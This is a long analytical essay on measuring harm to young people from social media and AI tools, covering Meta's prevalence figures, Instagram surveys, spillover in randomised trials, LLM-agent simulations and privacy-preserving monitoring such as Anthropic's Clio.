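Social media companies often publish the *prevalence* of rule-breaking content, an estimate of how often people see it. Meta's *Sharing results* lists prevalence among five measures the company uses for Facebook and Instagram. Prevalence is more informative than a count of deleted posts because it weights each rule-breaking post by how many times it was viewed, so a post that nobody saw adds nothing.

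Rosen (2021), Meta's vice-president of integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* that the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram from July to September 2021 was 0.05% to 0.06%, or five or six views in every 10,000.

In late June and early July of that year, Instagram had also run an *experience survey*, a survey of what has happened to people, whether or not it broke a rule. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta gives the results for a single week.

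| In the last seven days | All users | Aged 13–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Were the target of bullying | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% | 13.0% |

Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had been advising Instagram's well-being team, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about the gap in October 2021. Bejar (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that Zuckerberg never replied. Tennessee argued that Meta had used its prevalence figures to mislead parents about how common bullying was.

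The two sets of numbers look irreconcilable, but much of the gap could come from the choice of denominator. Suppose a user views 600 posts in a week, and each has a 0.055% chance of being bullying. The chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28

That is 28%, the same as the share of users who said they had witnessed bullying. Six hundred posts a week is fewer than 90 a day, which doesn't seem like a lot for a regular user. The calculation assumes that bullying is spread evenly across users, which it surely isn't, and that users and Meta define bullying the same way. Still, Meta's figure could have been accurate and misled parents, who want to know what will happen to a child in a week, not in a single view.

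The same caution applies to a comparison from a lawsuit by 33 states. Social Media Today reported that Meta had put hate speech at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, while 19.3% of Instagram users in another internal survey said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

Definitions probably explain part of the gap too. Instagram's survey counted insulting people or leaving them out, whereas Meta's prevalence figure, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, captures only bullying that reviewers can recognise without "a deeper understanding of context or meaning". The lunch-tray cartoon would almost certainly not count. Much else that upsets teenagers may not count either. Bejar testified that in half of the experiences teenagers had flagged to Facebook as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. He was describing work from before 2015 and gave no data,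 but his account fits the idea that harm depends on who sees a post and what has already happened between the people involved.

Meta denied that it had neglected the survey. A spokesperson called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and said the company acted on both, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). He also objected that the survey had not defined an unwanted advance precisely. The lack of a precise definition makes the 13% harder to interpret, although a strict one would have excluded some advances that teenagers didn't want.

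### How far to trust the survey

The survey had larger problems than that definition. The first results showed that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in a week, but Instagram's researchers later revised the figure to 13%. Bejar's email reported that 21.8% of that age group had been bullied, about twice the 10.8% in Tennessee's complaint. Even the lower figures are alarming, but a school or company that acted on the first ones would have believed the problem was nearly twice as common as the researchers later estimated.

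The most quoted result is the least useful. Bejar told the senators that 51% of users reported a negative experience every week. The researchers' slides, which became a court exhibit, contain a very similar figure, with 51.6% of respondents having experienced at least one "issue" in the past seven days (Meta, 2024). The 22 issues included threats, self-harm and sexual advances, but also seeing too many ads, having too small an audience and finding that the app had crashed. If Bejar's figure came from this survey, it doesn't mean that half of users were harmed. However, the researchers asked each person about only five of the issues, chosen at random, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher than 51.6%.

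The slides also show that the researchers asked for people's ages at the end, after nearly a third had dropped out. The results for teenagers therefore cover only those who finished. People who had just been bullied might have been keener to finish, or less able to face more questions, so the dropouts could have skewed the results in either direction.

Despite these faults, the survey provided information that prevalence could not. More than two-thirds of people who had received an unwanted sexual advance said it came in a private message. Nearly 94% of these advances came from strangers, whereas 14.6% of people who had been bullied knew the bully offline. A company could use the first two results to decide whose messages should reach a teenager. The third suggests that a school and a platform would find partly different harm if each ran a survey, since a school is best placed to deal with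 people its pupils know.

Instagram also used the survey to check its own recent changes. It withheld them from a group of users and asked that group some of the questions. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report seeing disturbing violence but more likely to worry about their data, so a company that tracked only violence would have counted the changes as a success.

Bejar wants companies to publish results like these every quarter. In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data. But one expert quoted in the article expects the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential, in which case parents will learn little from them.

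Researchers can adapt surveys to AI fairly easily. CDT and Thorn already ask young people about deepfakes, but their questions would miss the lunch-tray cartoon or ten mild jokes about Maya. A broader survey could ask pupils whether anyone had shared something about them that they didn't want shared, and then whether they thought someone had used AI to make it. It makes sense to ask about AI second because pupils often can't tell how a picture was made. If AI-made jokes increased while hand-drawn ones fell by the same amount, asking only about AI would exaggerate any increase in danger at the school.

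### Why more reports can be good news

An *incident report* is an account of a particular event that somebody sends to a school, a company or a public database. Reports include details that a percentage leaves out, such as who forwarded a picture and what a teacher did next. They can also reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to include in a survey, but they are a poor way to count how often harm occurs.

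According to Bejar, only 1% of Instagram users who had a negative experience reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Out of 100,000 users, about 51,000 would have a negative experience in a week, 510 would report it and ten would get the content removed. If the 51,000 include people who saw too many ads, many of them had nothing to report, so the true reporting rate for bullying may well be higher than 1%, but it would have to be many times higher for the number of reports to come close to the number of people affected.

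Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem, because their entries vary so much in size. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* covers about three million pictures, but it is a single entry in a monitor that compiles news reports about AI. A fake nude of one pupil could also be a single entry. Counting entries by month would show how often journalists wrote about AI incidents, but it would show very little about whether schools were safer.

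Reports of abuse can even rise because a school has improved. In another invented example, 40 pupils are targets of abuse in one year and 10% of them tell a teacher, so the school receives four reports. The next year it appoints someone whom pupils trust. The number of targets falls to 20, but half of them report the abuse, so the school receives ten reports. A governor who saw only the reports would think abuse had more than doubled, even though the number of targets had halved.

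Referrals can rise when adults learn what to look for. The Children and Young People's Centre for Justice, or CYCJ (2023), found that a Scottish pilot of contextual safeguarding made people more confident in identifying and responding to the criminal exploitation of children. If they acted on that confidence, they would presumably have made more referrals, even if the amount of exploitation had not changed.

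Reports can also fall without a setting becoming safer. At Facebook, Bejar's team let teenagers say that somebody was merely being annoying, and fewer reports then needed a moderator's attention. This was probably an improvement, since moderators had more time for serious cases, but it doesn't mean people had become kinder. Harsh punishments can also keep reports down, as they may have done at the English academy.

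An assessor can separate these explanations by surveying pupils about what happened to them and whether they told anyone. The extra reports are good news if the survey shows less harm and a larger share of harmed pupils telling someone, but not if it shows more harm and the same share telling someone. The survey is imperfect evidence, because pupils who have learned to trust teachers may also answer a questionnaire more honestly.

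### Whether anyone can get help

The fourth measure is access to trusted help, which is worth measuring separately because a school with few incidents this year may still be unprepared for the next incident. The girls in Louisiana knew whom to tell and went to her first thing in the morning, but doing so helped them little.

Bejar proposes asking teenagers whether they agree with two statements about what they would do if something bad happened: "I know what to do, and it is helpful" and "The actions I take help make the community safer." He wants to penalize companies where fewer than 90% agree. He gives no evidence for choosing 90%, and some teenagers will say no to almost anything a company asks. But the second statement is unusual because it is about other people, so the answers come close to showing whether help for one person also changed the setting.

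Companies often record whether people use a tool, which is easier than finding out whether it helped. When Bejar's team at Facebook first gave 13- and 14-year-olds a series of questions about bullying, 11% completed it. After the team rewrote the questions with teenagers' help and covered more kinds of problem, 82% did, even though there were more steps. The higher completion rate is good evidence that teenagers found the new version easier or more relevant, but it doesn't show that the bullying stopped. Bejar came to prefer asking, "Did you get help with what you needed?"

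In Instagram's survey, targets of bullying were among the people who felt least supported by the company. They felt about as unsupported as people who had trouble posting or thought Instagram had wrongly removed their content. Across all the issues, blocking or muting an account was the most common response, and talking to a parent or close friend was one of the least common. If classmates behave the same way, a teacher who waits for pupils to come forward will miss many problems.

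An assessor should ask everyone whether there is an adult they would tell, and ask those who have told someone whether it made things better, because a trusted adult may not help. Few people will be able to answer the second question, but their answers will be more useful.

### When harm moves elsewhere

A setting can become safer because the harm has moved, as it did when British fast-food restaurants switched off their internet. Online, moving takes a few seconds. Meta said in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The statement was written to urge TikTok and YouTube to accept the limits Meta had agreed to in the settlement. Meta would prefer its rivals to have the same limits, so this is weak evidence of how many teenagers move, but an assessor still has to check whether they do.

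Suppose that 30 pupils a term are targets of abuse in the year-group chat. The school gets the chat closed, and the number there drops to zero. If a survey then shows that 20 pupils are targets in smaller chats, where there had been none, the school has protected at most ten pupils, not 30. Closing the chat may still be worthwhile, but the smaller chats may have fewer bystanders willing to object, and the abuse there may be worse.

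To detect this, the assessor has to ask pupils about everything that happened to them, and only then ask where it happened. If the assessor asked only about the year-group chat, the results would show no harm. A company that removes a feature from its chatbot has the same problem, because its own records will show fewer cruel jokes whether pupils have stopped making them or switched to another chatbot.

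Harm can also move from one person to another. If the school taught Maya to avoid the chat and the others picked on a new target, a survey that followed only Maya would show success. A survey that covered the whole year group but didn't record who was affected would show no change. As in the chip shop example, an assessor needs both results.

### A draft assessment for one year group

An assessment of Maya's year group of 180 pupils could be short. The questions below are an untested draft based on the four parts of Firmin's framework.

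| Part of the framework | What to ask | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Target the setting | In the last 30 days, has anyone shared something about you that you didn't want shared? Have you seen this happen to somebody else? Where was it, what did other people do, and do you think someone used AI? | Every pupil in the year, including those who have left the chat |
| Work from child welfare law | What did the person who was hurt need, and did they get it? Did they have to change class, leave the chat or stay at home? | Pupils who have been targets, their parents, the safeguarding lead |
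| Form partnerships | Who is around when trouble starts, and what could they do about it? | Pupils whom others listen to, lunchtime staff, bus drivers, any company that supplies AI to the school |
| Measure outcomes in the setting | Is there an adult you would tell, and would it help? Are there places or chats you avoid? | Every pupil, in the same words each time |

Bus drivers are included because the Louisiana pictures were circulating on a school bus, and because Firmin and Lloyd list transport providers among the useful partners. The question about avoiding places is there because of pupils like the boy who kept arriving late to escape his attackers.

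The school should run the first survey before it introduces an AI product, or as soon as it can if pupils already use one. It could repeat a few of the questions after half a term, because a pile-on can begin and end in a week. It could repeat the whole survey at the same point in each school year, because inconsistent survey dates were one reason the Hackney comparison was hard to interpret. A major product update would also be a reason to ask again.

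One year group is too small to measure modest changes in rare harm. If nine of the 180 pupils said they had been targets and a year later only five did, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%, a school would need about 900 pupils in each survey. A school can better use a single year group's results to decide what to look into, while a developer could combine results from many schools to measure such changes. Proving that the product caused a change, even a large one, would take a trial. With so few pupils, a careless summary could also reveal who had said what.

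The school and the developer should decide in advance how they would respond to each possible result, because an unwelcome one is easy to explain away afterwards. A single fake nude of a pupil is enough reason for the school to help her and for the company that made the tool to stop it from producing such pictures. Milder harm requires a comparison between schools or year groups. If pile-ons at several schools tend to follow the chatbot's offer to draw a sequel, the developer should remove the offer for everyone. If one year group has many pile-ons and others with the same chatbot have few, the school should start with that year group, perhaps with the pupils whom others copy.

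Some results are a reason to change something in the school even if hardly anyone has been hurt. If only 40% of pupils know an adult they would tell, the school needs to raise that figure, and it would be unreasonable to blame the chatbot.

In a group chat among a dozen adult friends, it's enough for whoever added the assistant to ask each member privately whether they still want it there and whether it has ever embarrassed them. The company behind the assistant has a harder task, because the heaviest user is the easiest to ask and the least likely to have been targeted. The company could instead survey a random sample of everyone who reads the assistant's messages. If the quieter members were much less happy with the assistant than those who gave it instructions, the company could let any member limit what it may say about them.

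## How can a trial detect harm that passes between users?

Instagram checked its own changes with something like an *A/B test*, in which a company gives a feature to a random half of its users and compares them with the other half. Because the halves are chosen at random, any large difference between them is probably due to the feature.

This works only if one person's feature doesn't change another person's outcome, which statisticians call the assumption of *no interference*. The assumption is reasonable for a search engine testing a colour scheme, an example from *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013). The paper compares such a test to observing two parallel universes, one where everybody has the new colours and one where nobody does. When users affect each other, the two groups in the test no longer match those universes. *Spillover* is an effect of one person's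 use of a system on another person, such as the harm to the classmate in the cartoon story.

### A school where the test finds nothing

In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 4% are targets of abuse in a normal term. A developer gives an image tool to 500 pupils chosen at random, who use it to mock others without regard to who has the tool. By the end of term, 35 of the 500 pupils with the tool and 35 of the 500 without it have been targets.

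Victimisation is 7% in both halves, so the A/B test shows no difference. But without the tool, 40 pupils would have been targets instead of 70, so the true effect is an increase of 3 percentage points. A larger test of the same kind would still estimate the effect as zero, only more precisely.

The test could even make the tool look protective. Suppose pupils avoid mocking anyone who could retaliate with the same tool, so that 5% of pupils with the tool are targets, compared with 9% of those without it. There are still 70 targets in total, but the developer would conclude that the tool cut victimisation by 4 percentage points.

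An even spread of peer effects across a trial's groups can hide harm, and in the invented school it hides all of it. Researchers sometimes treat an even spread as reassuring. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), which describes an experiment with article feeds, argues that peer effects don't threaten its results because random assignment distributes them equally across the groups. The effects were probably small in that experiment, since fewer than 10% of users' contacts took part.

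Comparing the school with itself a term earlier would show the rise from 4% to 7% but not its cause, so the developer needs other schools where nobody has the tool.

### Four effects instead of one

To state the problem formally, let *zᵢ* be 1 if pupil *i* has the tool and 0 otherwise, and let **z** be the list of these values for all *N* pupils. *Yᵢ*(**z**) is 1 if pupil *i* becomes a target under that assignment. No interference means that *Yᵢ*(**z**) depends only on *zᵢ*. Ugander and colleagues want to estimate the average difference between giving a feature to everyone and giving it to no one:

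τ = (1/*N*) Σ [*Yᵢ*(1, …, 1) − *Yᵢ*(0, …, 0)]

Neither situation occurs in an A/B test in one school. Even the 3 points in the example are the effect of giving the tool to half the pupils, and giving it to all of them might do more or less harm.

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a solution in 2008, drawing on vaccine research, where one person's vaccination can protect someone else. They assumed *partial interference*, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains as interference within groups but not between them. They distinguished four effects, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* also uses. In the table, *Y*₁(*s*) is the average outcome for people who have the tool when a share *s* of their group has it, *Y*₀(*s*) is the average for people without it, and *Y*(*s*) is the average for everyone.

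| Effect | Definition | Targets chosen regardless of the tool | Pupils with the tool spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(*s*) | 7 − 7 = 0 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Indirect, or spillover | *Y*₀(*s*) − *Y*₀(0) | 7 − 4 = 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Total | *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(0) | 7 − 4 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Overall | *Y*(*s*) − *Y*(0) | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 4 = 3 |

An A/B test measures only the direct effect. A head teacher would care most about the overall effect, and a pupil who refused the tool would care about the indirect effect.

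### Giving the tool to whole groups

In a cluster trial, researchers randomly choose which schools get the tool, so every pupil in a school has the same *zᵢ*. If schools don't affect each other, the difference in average outcomes between the two groups of schools estimates τ.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) did this with small online groups. They put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss pets, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI help. In each of the others, all five members had the same AI writing tool, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies.

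People with the tools wrote longer comments, averaging 29 words with the chat assistant compared with 19 without AI. But all four tools led to more "dislike" reactions, and with three of them, people gave lower ratings to the replies they received.

Møller and colleagues conclude that AI made later conversation worse even for people who weren't using it. The comparison between whole groups is good evidence that the tools changed the overall discussion. The claim about non-users is weaker, because everyone in a treated group could use the tool and those who chose not to may have been different to begin with. To isolate the effect on non-users, the researchers would have needed to give the tool to only some members of each group.

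### Varying the share of users

Hudgens and Halloran's *two-stage design* can detect harm that passes between people. Researchers randomly assign each group a share of members who will get the tool, then randomly choose those members. They measure the spillover by comparing people without the tool across groups with different shares.

*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) describes an experiment in Zomba, Malawi, that offered cash to 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the schoolgirls in each area. Researchers could then test whether girls with no offer fared differently when more of their neighbours had one. For an image tool, the intermediate shares matter because harm may not rise steadily with use. Abuse might be worst when only ten pupils have the tool and the others cannot respond in kind. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), researchers varied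 the proportion of AI agents in groups playing a description game, and the groups did not change steadily as it increased.

The design has also worked with a real chatbot. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital. They randomly divided the doctors into two sets, then offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients booked with one set. The chatbot tended to warn patients about medicines and recommend tests. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test.

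If the doctors had changed their habits, their other patients would have been affected too. The researchers found no sign of such an effect. But only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so roughly one in twelve of a doctor's patients had consulted it, and more use might have produced a spillover. Doctors treating patients one at a time are also very different from pupils sharing a group chat.

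*Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* says researchers rarely conduct two-stage trials and can rarely justify them. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* says these trials may not be feasible when people's sets of contacts overlap. For example, a pupil may belong to the year-group chat, a football chat and a chat with cousins at another school, so researchers could not set the share of members treated in each chat separately.

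A small trial could easily miss spillover, so finding none isn't enough reason to analyse the results as an ordinary A/B test. Choosing the analysis based on the result of the spillover test also changes the chance of a false result. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) offers a correction for this second problem, but it can't make a small trial more sensitive.

### Classing people by their contacts

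An *exposure mapping* is a rule that sorts people by how much of a treatment reaches them, including through others. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, write it as *Dᵢ* = *f*(**z**, *θᵢ*), where *θᵢ* describes person *i*, for example by listing their friends. In a school, their simplest version has four classes:

| | At least one friend has the tool | No friend has it |
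|---|---|---|
| **Pupil has the tool** | Direct and indirect exposure | Direct exposure only |
| **Pupil doesn't have it** | Indirect exposure only | No exposure |

Comparing the two classes in the bottom row estimates spillover, but popular pupils are more likely to have a friend with the tool. If 10% of pupils have it, the chance of indirect exposure is about 41% for a pupil with five friends and about 88% for one with 20. A simple comparison would therefore mix the effect of the tool with the effect of being popular.

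Aronow and Samii correct for this by working out each pupil's probability *πᵢ*(*d*) of landing in class *d*, then giving more weight to pupils who were unlikely to land there:

Estimated average for class *d* = (1/*N*) Σ *Yᵢ* / *πᵢ*(*d*), summed over the pupils in class *d*

They checked the method on real friendship networks from American schools, using invented effects on how many after-school activities pupils joined. The true spillover was about half an activity per pupil. A simple comparison overstated it by 0.42, while the weighted estimates had no noticeable bias.

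The weights can't correct for a wrong exposure mapping. Friendship lists suit an experiment on encouragement, such as the 56-school study of conflict, but the pupil who mocks Maya may not be her friend. If his pictures reach her, the researcher will still put her in the "no exposure" class, and the tool will look safer because the harm to her is counted among unexposed pupils. If a cartoon can reach the whole year group, the right mapping may be whether anybody in the year has the tool. The researcher would then need other year groups for comparison.

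Large platforms lack the natural boundaries that schools have. Ugander and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook, proposed dividing the network into clusters of closely connected people and assigning each cluster at random. The experimenter might count someone as exposed if they have the feature and at least a share *q* of their contacts also have it.

Assigning whole clusters of users, rather than individuals, makes it much easier to find people who get the feature along with all their contacts. If a company flips a coin for every user, someone with 20 contacts has a one in two million chance of this. If the same 21 people fall into three clusters and the company flips a coin for each cluster, the chance is one in eight. Ugander and colleagues proved that assigning individuals can make the uncertainty of the estimate grow exponentially with the number of contacts, while well-chosen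 clusters keep the growth linear in some kinds of network. Some harm still passes between friends in different clusters, so the measured difference may be too small.

Outside researchers seldom have much control over a platform, so Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 volunteers saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. The altered feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own political party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers assigned feeds to individuals, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They plausibly expect that the benefit would grow as calmer users shared calmer posts, but their experiment doesn't test this.

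In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) see more room for independent experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and moderation tools. They also warn that isolating users from each other often removes the interactions that make a platform realistic. A cluster trial would keep those interactions, but researchers would have to persuade whole communities to join.

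### The price of a cluster trial

Pupils at one school share teachers, rumours and unwritten rules, so a second pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from a new one. The *design effect* measures this loss:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between schools rather than within them. With 100 pupils per school and *ρ* = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. A trial with 2,000 pupils in 20 schools therefore gives about as much information as 670 independent pupils would.

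Surveying more pupils in the same schools helps little. One hundred pupils from one school count as about 34 independent ones, 1,000 count as about 48, and no number would count as more than 50. The researcher has to recruit more schools, which costs more.

The table shows how large a trial must be to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm, with the conventional 5% significance threshold and half the schools as the comparison group.

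| Share of pupils harmed | Pupils needed if all were independent | Schools of 100 needed if *ρ* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 4% to 7% | About 1,800 | About 54 |
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | About 47,000 | About 1,400 |

A charity or university could perhaps run the first trial, but almost no one except a large company or a government could run the second. Severe harm can also be more clustered than the table assumes. If every incident had eight targets, like the eight girls in Louisiana, the victims of one incident would together provide little more information than a single victim. The design effect would be close to 8, and the second trial would need nearly 3,800 schools.

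Because severe harms such as fake nudes are rare, a trial that finds no increase in them provides little reassurance unless the trial is very large. Researchers can learn more from a smaller trial by measuring something common that tends to come before severe harm, such as pupils sharing unwanted pictures of each other, but they first need evidence that the two are linked. They don't need a trial to catch the worst outputs, since an ordinary test can do that.

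### When a trial would be unethical or too slow

Nobody should give pupils a nudification tool to measure the harm it causes. Consent is difficult even with a milder tool, because a pupil who declines to use it can still become a target. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) describes the public backlash after researchers used AI-generated content on Reddit to test how well it could persuade people, without asking them. A school trial would need consent from people besides the pupils who get the tool, and a rule for stopping early.

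A developer that plans to release a feature to every school can stagger the launch and randomize the order in which schools get it. Suppose 60 schools get a chatbot in three waves of 20, one wave each term. In the first term, the developer can compare the 20 schools that have it with the 40 that don't, and in the second term, 40 with 20. No comparison schools are left by the third term, so the trial could miss harm that takes a year to develop.

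A staggered launch exposes fewer pupils at first than a full launch, so the ethical objection is weaker, provided that the developer is willing to stop. It delays the full release by a few months. X didn't stagger the launch of Grok's edit button. Each wave must consist of whole schools, because releasing the chatbot to a third of the pupils in every school would have the same problem as the A/B test.

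**Withdrawing a feature.** When pupils already have a tool, the developer can remove one feature, such as the offer to draw a sequel, at randomly chosen schools. If pile-ons become rarer there than elsewhere, the feature was probably contributing to them. If nothing changes, the feature may be harmless, or pupils may have learned a habit they can keep up without it.

The hospital trial provides the closest evidence on which effects last after AI is withdrawn. Differences between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the trial ended. Patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests in the following months, but the reduction in their prescriptions faded. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It is a reason to keep measuring for some time after AI is withdrawn.

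Researchers can also expose real people to simulated bullying. In *Attention* (2026), young adults used a simulated social media feed in which an AI agent played a college student who posts about an acquaintance without realising that it is cyberbullying. Participants then read a short reflection on how serious the situation was and the value of speaking up. This is a fairly safe way to study bystanders, since no real person is the target, but participants may be more willing to speak up than they would be if they risked losing friends.

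### Simulated groups

Researchers can simulate a group of users with AI agents instead of people. They give each agent a personality, let the agents interact, and run the group again with a feature switched on. This takes hours instead of a school year, and nobody gets hurt. Whether the results apply to people depends on which human behavior the agents have to imitate.

LLM agents matched people's behavior quite well in a simple task. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed feeds of real posts from X to 13,835 agents and added news to some of the feeds. Each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised the share of news in the agents' activity by 1.33 or 1.11 points, depending on how much news the researchers had added. In an earlier experiment with people on YouTube, the figure was 1.36.

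That is a close match, though the two studies used different platforms and measured different behaviour. The researchers are less confident in another result. Moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect, but this may be because language models give extra weight to the start of a long text. The feeds came from a fixed pool of posts, so one agent's actions could not harm another.

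Agents can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, compared model outputs with archived tests on readers of the website Upworthy. The raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating the outputs closed the gap, but a developer needs human results to do that.

Groups are harder to imitate. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four people discussing controversial topics and built AI versions of the participants. The agents came to agree with each other far more than the people had. Training models on the human conversations reduced the problem but did not remove it. A simulated year group with the same fault might settle on kindness or cruelty much faster than real pupils would.

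Bullying is also hard to simulate because developers train many models to avoid being cruel. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written bullying chats with chats in which teenagers played bullies, victims and supporters. One scenario, about an awkward dancing video that spreads online, is close to the cartoon story. The models got the broad pattern right, including who had power over whom, but not the intensity or the timing. GPT-4o toned the abuse down and Grok-2 exaggerated it, while Llama 3.3 came closest but blurred the roles. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The teenagers were also acting, so even a perfect match would not prove that a simulation resembled real bullying.

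Small choices by the researcher can also determine the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. Reformatting an agent's description without changing its meaning shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for simulations that people use to judge policies or platform features.

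A developer could still use simulated year groups to decide which features to try first. If offering a sequel led to pile-ons in simulations with several models and wordings, that feature would be a good candidate for a staggered launch in a few dozen schools. The developer should write down the simulation's predictions before the launch and compare them with what the pupils report. Unless a few such predictions had proved correct, the developer would have little reason to trust a simulation of a feature too dangerous to try on real pupils.

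## Can settings be monitored without putting everyone under surveillance?

A termly survey would detect a week-long pile-on too late to stop it. Somebody could notice it in time only by watching what pupils send each other, and most of those pupils would have done nothing wrong. People working on contextual safeguarding debated this before anyone applied the idea to AI, and members of Firmin's own research team made some of the sharpest criticisms.

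### Watching over or working with

*Watching over or Working with* (Wroe and Lloyd, 2020) draws on five earlier studies to set out criteria for judging whether a project builds trust with young people or puts them under surveillance. The table gives the main criteria.

| | Signs of trust | Signs of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Young people's current needs and wishes, with respect for their privacy | Preventing crime or future threats, often among groups already heavily policed |
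| Method | Sharing data for its intended purpose, with informed consent | Gathering large amounts of personal data and reusing it without telling people |
| Impact | Young people feel safer and trust professionals more | Young people stop asking for help, and may lose chances of work, housing or education |

They applied these criteria to two projects. In one, a regional project on child exploitation, staff used police data to list young people they thought were involved, including their addresses, ethnicity and supposed gang links. The young people didn't know about the list. The project referred only 7% of them to its support service. Half of those referred engaged with it, and just over half of that group reported being less involved afterwards, or about 18 of every 1,000 young people on the list.

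In the other project, social workers and youth workers assessed a neighbourhood after two assaults. They met a panel of ten young people every week and named no individuals at the meeting where a plan was agreed. This was much closer to working with people, but some of the information came from social media, and residents who hadn't been contacted didn't know about the assessment. Wroe and Lloyd warn against treating data about places as a loophole in privacy law. They ask how to judge a project that makes 20 young people safer by monitoring 150 others without consent, and they fear contextual safeguarding could become a "Trojan horse" for surveillance.

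*Relationship of trust and surveillance in the first national piloting* (Wroe and Manister, 2024) later applied the criteria to work by nine social care teams in England and Wales. The teams had run 18 pilots, three of which the paper analysed closely. All three mixed trust with surveillance but relied too much on surveillance. One social worker used a friendship assessment to show that a boy who was present at a stabbing had no gang ties. But staff at another meeting hoped that social workers would report details such as a young person's new trainers or phone to an intelligence system. Police also patrolled one area in riot vans.

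Three pilots chosen for their variety can't show how common such surveillance is. But Firmin's research programme had supported them, so it is hard to blame the results on outsiders misreading the framework.

The approach's developers accept much of the criticism but deny that surveillance follows from their idea. *Relational epistemic safety* (Owens, Walker and Bradbury-Leather, 2024) blames "(mis)interpretations" of the approach for practice that overrides young people's rights, and notes that the framework has included values such as collaboration since 2020. In her lecture, Firmin admitted that she had "naively thought" it would be enough to move these cases from criminal justice to child protection. Some services stopped treating young people as criminals but found other ways to control them. She also told the NSPCC that too much surveillance and too few protective relationships can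 drive young people into places where adults can't see them.

This reply is candid but offers little reassurance about AI. Some social workers slipped into gathering intelligence despite their professional duty to put a child's welfare first, and AI companies have no such tradition and hold far more data.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude, without employees reading their conversations. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

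Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so monitoring is cheap for the provider. The burden falls mostly on users, because software examines their private conversations and they have to trust the company's safeguards.

Clio can reveal some harm that tests of single conversations miss. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinating abuse, and Anthropic removed them. Ten mild jokes about Maya pose a similar problem, since each is acceptable alone.

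The privacy safeguards would probably hide the jokes, though. Clio would leave out Maya's name and might discard ten conversations as too few. Tamkin and colleagues also treat information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15. A year group of 180 is not much bigger than that village, so a setting-level assessment needs information close to what Clio is designed to conceal.

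For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum group sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This version might detect the jokes if all ten pupils used Claude, but it gives up much of the privacy. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts on the basis of Clio's groups alone, which is sensible because automated systems easily make mistakes. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find that its other filters had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

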